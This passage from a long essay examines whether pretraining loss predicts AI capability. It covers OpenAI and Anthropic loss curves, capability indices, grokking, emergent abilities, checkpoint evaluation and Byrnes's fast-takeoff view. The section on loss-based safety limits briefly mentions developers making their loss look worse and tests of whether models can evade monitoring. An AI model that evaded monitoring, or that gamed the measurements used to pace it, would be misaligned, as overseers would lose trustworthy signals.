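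A more ordinary explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026) writes in *gw's Shortform* that it is close to common knowledge that the company failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining, applied the accumulated research and then used its spare compute for a few larger runs in quick succession. gw doesn't insist that this is true but calls it the null hypothesis to beat. If this explanation is right, the curve should flatten once OpenAI has used up the backlog. The internal model at 0.732 shows no sign of flattening, but it is only one data point.

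The break could also be a measurement artifact. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects it is, as thezvi reports, partly because OpenAI measured the loss on code and its recent models trained with more emphasis on code. They could have improved at predicting code without improving as much at everything else. OpenAI also concedes that its held-out dataset is small. In addition, OpenAI changed the tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer one has a larger vocabulary and tends to cut text into longer tokens, which raises the loss per token. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the chart understates the progress between those two models, and part of the flat stretch is an artifact. The tokenizer change can't explain the 2026 break, though, because it happened in 2024.

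Anthropic's figures offer a partial check. Its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's loss curve that December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in reply to Pachocki. The numbers appear in an account of the reply by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.279 in June 2024 and Claude Mythos Preview 0.250 in April 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic has released, has a loss of 0.237.

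Anthropic's loss curve steepened much less than OpenAI's in 2026, although 机器之心 describes it as dropping steeply. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview. Its best unreleased model reached 0.225 in November 2026, a fall of about 0.043 a year since April. That is roughly twice the earlier pace, compared with seven times at OpenAI. If a general change in AI research had caused OpenAI's break, Anthropic's curve would probably show one of similar size. It doesn't, which favours gw's explanation or Ord's.

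Anthropic's losses per token are about a third of OpenAI's, but this doesn't show whose models predict better. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word. Dividing the total loss on a text by its length in characters or bytes, instead of tokens, corrects for this. Suppose one model splits a 1,000-character passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, and another splits it into 400 tokens with an average loss of 0.60. The total losses are 225 and 240, or 0.225 and 0.240 per character, so the model with the higher loss per token predicts the passage better. Even with this correction, both companies would have to test their models on the same text, and neither has published results on the other's text.

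### A single number for general capability

Testing whether capability rises as loss falls requires a measure of capability that can compare models released several years apart. A single benchmark can't do this, because it is either too easy for the newer models or too hard for the older ones. The most widely used measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

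The index borrows its method, item response theory, from the design of exams. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) spells out a version for a companion index of mathematics questions. The probability that model i answers question j correctly is

σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With a = 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, a model one unit above it 73%, and a model two units above it 88%. Software estimates all the abilities and difficulties together. It can place two models that never took the same test on one scale, as long as other models took both tests. The ECI uses whole benchmarks instead of single questions.

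Epoch AI then rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. The zero point is arbitrary, so a model at 180 isn't 20% more capable than one at 150.

One number can summarize dozens of benchmarks because a model that does well on one tends to do well on the rest. Statisticians call this a common factor. Developers can use it to rank models and guess their scores on tests they haven't taken, but it doesn't show that the models have a single underlying ability. Newer models usually have more compute, better data and more RL, and any of these could improve both mathematics and programming even if the two skills had little in common. Two models with the same overall score can also have quite different strengths.

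The choice of benchmarks matters too. Epoch AI found that reasoning models had sped up progress on three measures, including the ECI. These models go through heavy RL and write out a long chain of thought before answering. But all three measures lean toward mathematics and programming, where RL is easy to apply because software can check the answers. A fourth measure, based on a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no speed-up, though it had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models.

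Benchmark scores may also overstate what models can do in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) examined estimates, extrapolated from ECI scores, of the length of tasks AI can complete with 80% success. The estimated lengths were 33 times those OpenAI measured on its own internal work, and 41 times those Google measured on its own. So the ECI is a fair measure of competence on tasks that resemble tests, but a weaker measure of general capability.

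### Comparing loss with capability

机器之心 gives scores for both companies' models on Anthropic's in-house version of the index, which Anthropic calls AECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
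| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

(Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal setup and OpenAI's as the public gets them, so the scores are best compared within one company.)

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher, a larger gap than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that RL produced much of that gain. GPT-4o and o1 make a cleaner comparison because they share a point on OpenAI's chart, and the gap between them is 15.5 points. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released without reasoning training, has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower.

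The same table also contains evidence that loss matters. Neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o uses long chains of thought, and the one with the lower loss scores 10 points higher. Among the 2026 Claude models, scores rise as loss falls, except that the August internal model has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 and a slightly lower score. But these models also appeared roughly in order of falling loss, so Anthropic's later training was probably improving over the same months, and the table can't separate the two causes.

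OpenAI's pretraining loss and its ECI scores improved fastest at different times, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed relationship between loss and capability. The blogger nostalgebraist writes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of short posts, that OpenAI's ECI scores began to climb about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat during its 2024 speed-up. In 2026 the loss began to fall 4 to 10 times faster, according to METR's estimate as reported by 机器之心, but METR found no comparable speed-up in the ECI.

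Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to separate the two causes with statistics. He took 19 open reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and measured the log-perplexity of their base models himself. All of his test text was newer than the models' training data, and he adjusted the results for differences in tokenizers. He then fitted a linear formula:

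ECI = k + m × (log-perplexity of the base model) + n × (release date)

The coefficient n measures how much models improve per year when their base models predict equally well. It was 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), while the best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period. The ratio is 52% (interval 35% to 75%), so roughly half of the progress in open models came from something other than lower pretraining loss, mostly from better training after pretraining.

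The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in the scores. That is less impressive than it sounds, because newer base models tend to have lower loss, and with 19 models the fit can't separate the effects of loss and release date very precisely. Ivanov also found that the estimate changes more when he restricts the data to a single lab, though 52% stays within the error bars. He is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

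His data do bear on Ord's worry about code. He measured perplexity on code, web text and a miscellaneous mix. The three correlated strongly, and the result was nearly the same with any of them. A loss measured on code is therefore less likely to be badly misleading, but OpenAI's training data may have shifted toward code more than the open models' data did.

Pachocki could accept most of this. In his account, pretraining supplies the ability and RL harnesses it, so o1 would have outperformed GPT-4o because RL let it use ability the base model already had. The label beside GPT-4 on his chart, about thinking before answering, fits this reading. The remaining disagreement is over how much RL can add before a better base model becomes necessary. If the loss sets a ceiling, gains at a fixed loss should eventually shrink. Ivanov's formula can't show this slowdown because it assumes the same gain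 every year.

### Loss as a shared safety limit

Pachocki published the record partly to support his proposal that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross these limits until methods for understanding and monitoring AI reach a concrete milestone, such as a successor to reading a model's chain of thought. He doesn't say what the first limit should be or, as 日本時事新聞 notes, who would verify or enforce it. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it to set limits. Loss doesn't reflect gains from RL, so a limit could have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through. Developers could also make their loss look worse at almost no cost, for instance by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, because customers don't pay for pretraining loss. And a cap on pretraining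 would push companies toward heavier RL, which he considers riskier. Anthropic would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores after full training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. If Ivanov's estimate holds for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity alone would at most halve the speed of progress.

### Using the record to judge a run

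These drawbacks matter less to a team judging its own run, because it has no reason to misreport its loss, can test every model on the same text, and knows how much later training each one had. Kaplan says loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

The comparison has to use the forecast final loss, because the published figures are for finished base models. Suppose that in August 2026 a team at OpenAI had a run at 0.86 with the learning rate still high, and expected it to end at 0.80. Its current loss would place it between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but its expected final loss would put it ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, at 0.828. With the same later training, it should then be at least as capable as Sol on most tasks. Poor test scores at that stage would be weak evidence against the run, because o1 gained 15.5 points over GPT-4o with no change in loss.

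But the same 15.5 points are also an argument for spending the money on further RL for a base model the company already owns, rather than on a new base model that lowers the loss by 0.03. In OpenAI's record, the RL sometimes produced larger gains.

Once a run's loss falls below the lowest in the record, the team has no finished model to compare it with. The team can expect the model to improve, but the record doesn't show which abilities it will gain. The AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom thezvi quotes, wrote of OpenAI's chart, "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be and thinks OpenAI may not be testing for them yet. The internal model is only 0.032 above that range, and OpenAI lowered log-perplexity by more than that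 in the two months between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

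## Learning that test scores do not show: modular addition and emergent abilities

A model's test scores can stay no better than guessing while the model is already learning what the test measures. In tiny networks that learn arithmetic, researchers found this progress by examining the weights. In large language models whose abilities seem to appear suddenly, much of the progress was visible in the probabilities the models gave to the right answers, but the usual scores did not reflect it.

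### Networks that memorize first and generalize much later

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks at OpenAI to fill in tables of modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 97, for example, the number after 96 is 0. One table listed the result of dividing each number by each other number, and the network trained on half of the entries. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4.

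The network had about 400,000 weights and got nearly all of the training entries right within 1,000 steps. After 100,000 steps, it was still doing little better than guessing on the other half of the table, and it took close to a million steps to get nearly all of those entries right. Power and colleagues called this late success grokking.

The held-out loss was even more misleading than the accuracy. It rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it began to fall. Developers of small models often stop training when the held-out loss starts to rise, because a rise usually means the model is memorizing. This network was memorizing, but stopping then would have ended the run after about a ten-thousandth of the steps it needed.

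Power and colleagues picked the settings for this run to show how late generalization can begin. The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. On another table, with 25% to 30% of the entries available for training, removing one percentage point made the median delay 40% to 50% longer. Removing five points would then make it roughly five to eight times as long. With plenty of data, the delay mostly disappears, and the network improves on training examples and unseen ones together. Weight decay more than halved the data the network needed to generalize, compared with most of the other settings they tried.

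### The mechanism behind the jump

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered such a network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. The network was a one-layer transformer that learned to add modulo 113 from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It began to add new pairs correctly after about 10,000 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training examples).

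They found that the network adds by turning around a circle. If each number n sits n/113 of the way round, adding 100 and 50 means turning through 100/113 of a circle and then another 50/113. The total is one full turn plus 37/113. A full turn leads back to the start, so the result is the position of 37, which is the right answer because 150 − 113 = 37.

In the network, the circle consists of sines and cosines. For a frequency w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number, the network computes the sine and cosine of wa and wb and combines them with a school identity:

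cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

It does the same for the sine. Then it gives every possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. A single frequency separates the answers poorly, because the highest-scoring wrong answer gets 0.998. The network uses five frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the scores. Only the right answer is at or near the peak of all five waves.

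Nanda and colleagues tested this account by deleting parts of the network's output. When they deleted the five frequencies, the network did no better than chance. When they kept those five and deleted nearly everything else, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest had been making the network's predictions slightly worse.

Once they knew the mechanism, they used two measures to track how much of it each saved checkpoint contained. The restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain, so it falls as the circle method gets better. The excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when those five are removed. A network that relies on memory hardly needs them, so the excluded loss rises as the network comes to depend on the circle method.

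| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

For 8,000 epochs the training loss and the test loss were both flat, and anyone watching only those would have thought that the network had stopped learning. It was building the circle method the whole time. The jump in test accuracy came afterwards, during cleanup, as the network shed what it had memorized. Weight decay seems to drive both changes. Memorizing and adding on a circle both fit the training data, but the circle needs smaller weights, so a steady pressure toward small weights favours it. Nanda and colleagues' networks never generalized on this task without weight decay or something similar. (The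 division network did so without weight decay, so other things can play the same part, perhaps the noise from small batches.)

None of this would have helped someone deciding in epoch 5,000 whether to continue. Computing the restricted loss requires the five frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues read off the finished network. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains the choice of frequencies by a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which random starting weights favour some over others. A second run would therefore probably settle on a different set, which makes the frequencies look even harder to know in advance. Even with both measures, Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come.

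### Looking for the same pattern in pretraining

There is good reason to doubt that language models grok in this way, because in pretraining they see most passages about once instead of going over a small, fixed set of examples thousands of times. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) tracked how language models come to represent numbers. They too developed periodic structure, with periods of 2, 5 and 10, but it grew smoothly from the start of training.

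*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) did find delayed generalization in a language model of practical size, but different groups of training data passed from memorized to generalized at different times. Many small jumps at scattered times would look smooth in an average, so the two results may well be compatible. The model was a mixture of experts, and as a group of data generalized, the paths that different examples took through the model's parts became more alike. Measuring these paths takes almost no compute and needs no test set. It is also more practical during a run than Nanda and colleagues' measures, because it doesn't require knowing how the model solves any particular task. It is less informative, though, because it doesn't identify which ability is developing.

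Researchers have a more specific early sign for one simple ability, copying. After reading "Captain Ahab", a language model with this ability predicts "Ahab" after the next "Captain". It does this with two components. One records, at every token, which token came just before. The other, called an induction head, uses these records to find the earlier "Captain" and copy what followed it.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) looked for both components in public checkpoints of Pythia, a family of small open models. After 1.07 billion tokens, repetition in the text lowered the loss by only 0.022, and the induction score was 0.019. The component that records the previous token already scored 0.37, about ten times its starting level. At the next checkpoint tested, repetition lowered the loss by 9.7 and the induction score was 0.93. The previous-token component developed first in all seven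 sets of models tested, which came from three families. But researchers could look for this sign, too, only because earlier work had explained how models copy text. Nobody has a comparable explanation of how a model learns to prove theorems or debug a large program.

A weak early checkpoint may also contain knowledge that doesn't show in its answers. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) separates a model's hidden states, which are the internal numbers it computes for each token, from the readout, which is the final step that turns those numbers into probabilities. Early in pretraining, the readout lags behind the hidden states, so the outputs can understate what the hidden states contain. The lag shrinks during training, so it is a weak explanation for bad scores at the halfway mark.

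### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly with scale

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of three-digit addition and similar sums until they reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute. When these scores are plotted against model size, each point is a separate finished model, so the flat part of the curve covers a range of sizes rather than part of a single training run.

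Developers can easily misread a test score that stays flat as models grow. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored at chance on it, even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective, and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later scored above chance without that change, using about eight times as much compute as GPT-3.

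Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the scoring. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes them as saying that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities", while continuous metrics show smooth and predictable change. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if all ten are right. If the model gives each correct token probability p, its chance of a correct answer is p^10.

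| Probability of each correct token | Loss per token | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.001 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.74 |

Half of the total fall in the loss happens between the first and second rows, where the score rises from 0.1% to 3%. On a test with a hundred questions, that gain is hard to tell from no progress. The small step from 0.9 to 0.97 adds 39 points.

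Wei and colleagues had already checked six emergent tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that on all six the loss on the correct answers improved while the ordinary score was still at chance. But they didn't think scoring explained everything. On three tasks with written answers, the jump remained even with partial credit. Other emergent tasks were classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice, so the model doesn't have to get a long string of tokens right.

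The strongest evidence against a pure scoring effect comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). It tested checkpoints on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and on a similar Chinese test. Besides accuracy, it used two smooth measures: the probability of the correct choice, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the choices. All three measures stayed flat until the pretraining loss fell below the same value, and then improved.

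I think both sides are partly right. When a long answer must be exactly right, the arithmetic in the table guarantees a jump, but it can't explain the bend on MMLU. It can't explain grokking either, because the test loss in Nanda and colleagues' network also dropped suddenly, even though it is a continuous measure. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) uses continuous measures to argue that small language models also go through some abrupt reorganization.

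The loss threshold is the more useful finding for a team in the middle of a run. If other models began to do well on a test at a loss of 2.2, a bad score is unsurprising in a run that is at 2.4 and should end at 2.0. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports this pattern in an English and Italian model. Early checkpoints scored about 25% on MMLU, the score expected from guessing among four choices, while perplexity fell steadily in both languages. By the end of the third phase of pretraining, the score was about 55%.

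### Why multiple-choice scores are harder to predict

A multiple-choice score also depends on how the model divides probability among the wrong choices. Suppose the correct choice has a probability of 0.4. The model answers correctly if the other three have 0.2 each, but wrongly if one of them has 0.5.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* measures how closely results track compute at each step from the raw probabilities to the final score. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute on about 90% of the questions. After the probabilities of the listed choices were rescaled to add up to 1, the correlation was that high on only 40%. Converting the probabilities into right and wrong answers weakened the correlation further. Using the Brier score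 instead did little to restore it, because that score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong choices.

A larger test doesn't remove the problem, because the effects of the wrong choices don't cancel out across questions. To forecast the score, a team would have to forecast the probability of every wrong choice on every question. The log-probability of the correct answer, before any comparison with the other choices, is much easier to follow.

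### Finer ways to test a checkpoint

When a model has to write its answer, the simplest remedy is to measure its pass rate over many attempts, as OpenAI did for its GPT-4 forecast. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) let a model keep answering a question until it had succeeded once or twice, up to a limit of about 100,000 attempts. They preferred this to a smoother metric because it measures whether the answer works, which is what people care about.

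Their small models succeeded in around 1 in 100,000 attempts on tasks where an ordinary test would have shown zero, and the success rates rose steadily with model size. They fitted a curve much like OpenAI's and used it to predict the coding performance of a model with 2.4 billion parameters to within 0.05% before training it. On some tasks, performance rose faster than the curve's formula allows, so a forecast would have been too low.

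Measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 on a hundred questions takes about ten million attempts. The method also doesn't work for multiple choice, where a model that knows nothing succeeds a quarter of the time. (RL has a related difficulty, since a model that never succeeds earns no reward to learn from.)

Another option is to fine-tune a copy of the checkpoint, which means training it briefly on examples of the task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuned models begin to beat chance at a higher pretraining loss, and so earlier in training, than models that only see a few examples in the prompt. More fine-tuning data moves the point earlier still. They describe the score with a bent line:

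score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the pretraining loss, B is the score from guessing, and E is the loss at which the score starts to rise. To predict E for the ordinary model, they fine-tuned several weak checkpoints on different amounts of data D and fitted

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

They then extended the curve down to the few examples in an ordinary prompt. They fitted it to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model, nearly all of which scored at chance, and tested it on models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the actual loss.

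How far ahead this works depends on the task. Snell and colleagues could predict the rise on MMLU from models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to show it, and on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from models with 3.9 times less. On the other two benchmarks the factors were 1.9 and 2.3. These factors are far smaller than the thousandfold range of the GPT-4 forecast, but OpenAI had left out the problems that small models could never solve. They also suit the decision about an unfinished run quite well, because a run at its halfway mark will end with twice the compute it has used so far, and a run at the quarter mark with four times.

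A successful fine-tune doesn't prove the ability was already in the model. Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning brings out a latent ability or speeds up a change that would have come later. They also suspect it may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. Their most ambitious forecast was that Llama 2 models would begin to solve APPS, a hard programming benchmark, at about 325 billion parameters. Meta never trained a Llama 2 model that large, so nobody can check the forecast.

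The cheapest remedy is to change the scoring. Bits-per-byte is the model's total loss on the correct answer, counted in bits and divided by the answer's length:

bits-per-byte = −log₂ p(correct answer) / bytes in the answer

The word "mitochondria" is 12 bytes long. A checkpoint that gives it a probability of 1 in 4,096 needs 12 bits to encode it, or 1 bit per byte. A later checkpoint that gives it a probability of 1 in 64 needs 6 bits, or 0.5 bits per byte. Both would probably write something else if asked, so the ordinary test score would not change.

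*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this helps. It defines a benchmark's signal as the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of similar-sized models, divided by the average score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints, also divided by the average. This noise can be large. The ARC Challenge score of one model with a billion parameters varied by up to 1.7 points over its final 30 checkpoints.

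They also tested whether small models could be used to pick the better of two training datasets. For every pair among 25 datasets, they checked whether the dataset that gave the better model at 150 million parameters also did so at 1 billion. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits-per-byte | Pairs ranked correctly, usual score | Pairs ranked correctly, bits-per-byte |
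|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH (mathematics) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 6.1 | 25.1 | 74.3% | 95.7% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| SQuAD (reading) | 23.8 | 29.0 | 59.7% | 61.7% |
| Average of all 30 | 10.0 | 31.5 | 77.0% | 83.7% |

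Bits-per-byte helps most in mathematics and programming, where small models almost never produce a correct answer. With the usual score, the two mathematics benchmarks ranked the datasets no better than chance. Bits-per-byte made forecasts of a 13-billion-parameter model's results more accurate on 73% of the benchmarks, but on SQuAD it raised the forecast error from 7.6% to 27.8%.

Heineman and colleagues then ranked models partway through training and compared that ranking with the final one. At almost every point in the run, averaging each model's scores over its recent checkpoints gave a closer match than using the latest checkpoint alone. A team comparing a half-trained model with an earlier one can do this with scores it already has.

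Bits-per-byte can misjudge ability because it measures the probability of one reference answer, and most programming problems have many correct solutions. A model might come to favour the reference's style without getting better at programming, or solve the problem in a way the reference doesn't cover. The measure is best used to see whether a model is changing, alongside repeated attempts at the task to see whether the model can do it.

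### Flat curves that stay flat

Failures to generalize are easier to overlook than late successes. Power and colleagues reported some in the same paper. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, their network never generalized within the available steps, even when trained on 95% of the table's entries. *Too Big to Think* (2025) describes a small transformer trained on arithmetic for 1.5 million steps in the hope of grokking. It reached about 98% on the kinds of sums it was trained on but stayed at 0% on a held-out combination. Chance can also matter. In *Convergent Evolution*, one network learning three-digit addition grokked after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens, but another with the same settings and a different random start never did.

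The BIG-Bench results give a rough idea of how often language models start to beat chance on tasks where earlier models could not. Wei and colleagues classified 87 tasks as still at chance for every GPT-3 and LaMDA model (LaMDA was an earlier Google family). PaLM beat chance on 42 of them but not on the other 45. Far stronger models have appeared since, and they presumably beat chance on many of those 45. But on 14 of the 42, a smaller PaLM was enough, although it had used less compute than the largest GPT-3. Better data or a better design probably explains those 14, and the older models might never have beaten chance on them with more training.

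Even tasks that respond to scale often do so irregularly. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamines 46 tasks from an earlier study and finds smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On the other 28, scores jumped, fell, reversed direction, varied too much to interpret or showed no trend. Details of the test could completely change the trend. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, improved steadily in one study but rose and fell in another that used some of the same training data.

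*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) shows how alike the two kinds of flat curve can look. It tracked four open models in the OLMo-2 family as they learned to compare two things. All four used the same shortcuts, relying first on how common each name was and then on its position in the question. The 32-billion-parameter model switched to a correct method after about 400 billion tokens and the 13-billion-parameter model after about a trillion, but the 1- and 7-billion-parameter models never did. At 900 billion tokens, the 13-billion-parameter model was still using the same shortcut as the two that never learned the task.

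## How far the comparison with a growing child helps

A flat test score can come before either success or failure, so people unsure which to expect often compare the model to a child. A baby can't talk, count or plan, yet nobody concludes that it will never be intelligent. Perhaps people should be just as patient with a weak early model.

### Turing's child machine

The comparison is about as old as AI. Turing (1950) estimated that about sixty programmers would need fifty years to write an adult mind by hand. He proposed writing a program for a child's mind instead and educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and assumed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

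The comparison with a growing child easily becomes an argument for patience. People develop adult intelligence through a long learning process and show little of it at the start. Training a model is also a long learning process, so a model that shows little intelligence at the start may still be on course.

Turing didn't expect anyone to find a good child machine at the first attempt. The experimenter would teach one machine, see how well it learned, then try another and see whether it was better or worse. He compared the process to evolution, which discards most of what it tries, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He would judge a machine by how well it learned compared with another, not by how much it knew at some early point. He expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what went on inside the pupil but still able to predict its behaviour to some extent,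 above all in the later education of a machine of "well-tried design". A new kind of training run has no well-tried design behind it.

### Measuring a run in human lifetimes

To use the comparison, a team needs some idea of how old its model is in human terms. The best-known attempt at a conversion comes from the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who called it the lifetime anchor in a 2020 draft report on when AI might transform the world. Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, goes through the calculation. It starts from a middle estimate of the computing needed to simulate a brain, 10^15 FLOP per second, and multiplies by 30 years, or about 10^9 seconds:

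10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

Cotra then multiplied the result by an inefficiency factor centred on 1,000, which gives 10^27 FLOP. She did this because current models need far more data than a person does, and because human-made devices usually take more energy to make and run than their natural counterparts. She gave the approach a weight of only 5% in her forecast. One of her doubts was that 10^24 FLOP would have cost only about $10 million in 2019. Many companies could have paid several times that, and none had produced an AI of the kind she meant.

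Byrnes thinks the factor of 1,000 counts the same inefficiency twice, because the figure of 10^15 already converts neurons into computer operations. His own guess for the factor is far below 1, because a chip could run the brain's learning method directly instead of imitating the neurons that carry it out. For example, some small circuits of neurons only produce a steady rhythm, and a programmer could replace one with a single line of code using a sine function.

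The disagreement makes the conversion useless for assigning a human age to a model during a real run. Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 took about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP to pretrain. At 10^24 FLOP per 30-year lifetime, that is 24 lifetimes, and the model passed the first after 4% of the run. If a lifetime takes 1,000 times more compute, the whole run equals about nine months. The gap between model and human is larger when measured in words. A commenter on Byrnes's post estimates that a person hears, reads and thinks at most about a billion words in a lifetime. K2-Horizon's largest model processed that much text in a few dozen of its 450,000 training steps.

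Byrnes also asks how long a brain-like system would take to train in real time, since a 30-year wait would rule the project out. DeepMind trained AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, with about 10^23 FLOP in 14 days. Ten times as much compute on the same hardware would take 140 days, so the learner would go through 30 years of experience at about 80 times real speed. This assumes the training can be split across many chips as well as AlphaStar's was.

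How far the comparison with a growing child helps depends on whether a brain-like learner can have several experiences at once. Byrnes imagines ten copies of a model with the mind of an eight-year-old. For an hour, one copy reads about trucks, another watches a baking show and another builds a sandcastle in virtual reality. He considers whether the developers could then merge everything the copies learned into one model. Current training does something like this at every step, when it combines corrections from many different texts, but brains never do. Byrnes expects merging to work only partly, because some things have to be learned in order, such as multiplication before exponentiation. By 2025 he was guessing that training from random weights to adult level would take a couple of weeks. He also thinks one or two full-length runs might be enough, alongside many smaller studies, and that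 developers could probably salvage a partly trained model that had gone wrong.

If he is right about the time, a team unsure about its model would lose fairly little by waiting a few more weeks to see how it develops.

### A learner that looks useless until late

Byrnes (2025) makes a stronger claim about late development in *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects someone eventually to discover a learning algorithm like that of the human cortex, and expects AI built on it to seem irrelevant to general intelligence until it is almost finished. He thinks getting from its first clearly impressive result to an AI far better than people at nearly everything might take 0 to 30 person-years of research and 0 to 2 calendar years. At the low end, one training run could reach both points, perhaps in the same week.

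Byrnes's main reason is that language models become useful early because they imitate human text, which already contains the results of human thinking. A brain-like learner would have to start from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. Before it could do any valuable intellectual work, it would need to use language and figure out things it hadn't understood. He thinks a system able to do this would already have nearly everything it needed to overtake people.

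The claim depends partly on his standard for "impressive", which is roughly that the system does things language models can't. Language models can do a great deal, so a new kind of system could make a lot of progress without meeting that standard or interesting anyone outside the project.

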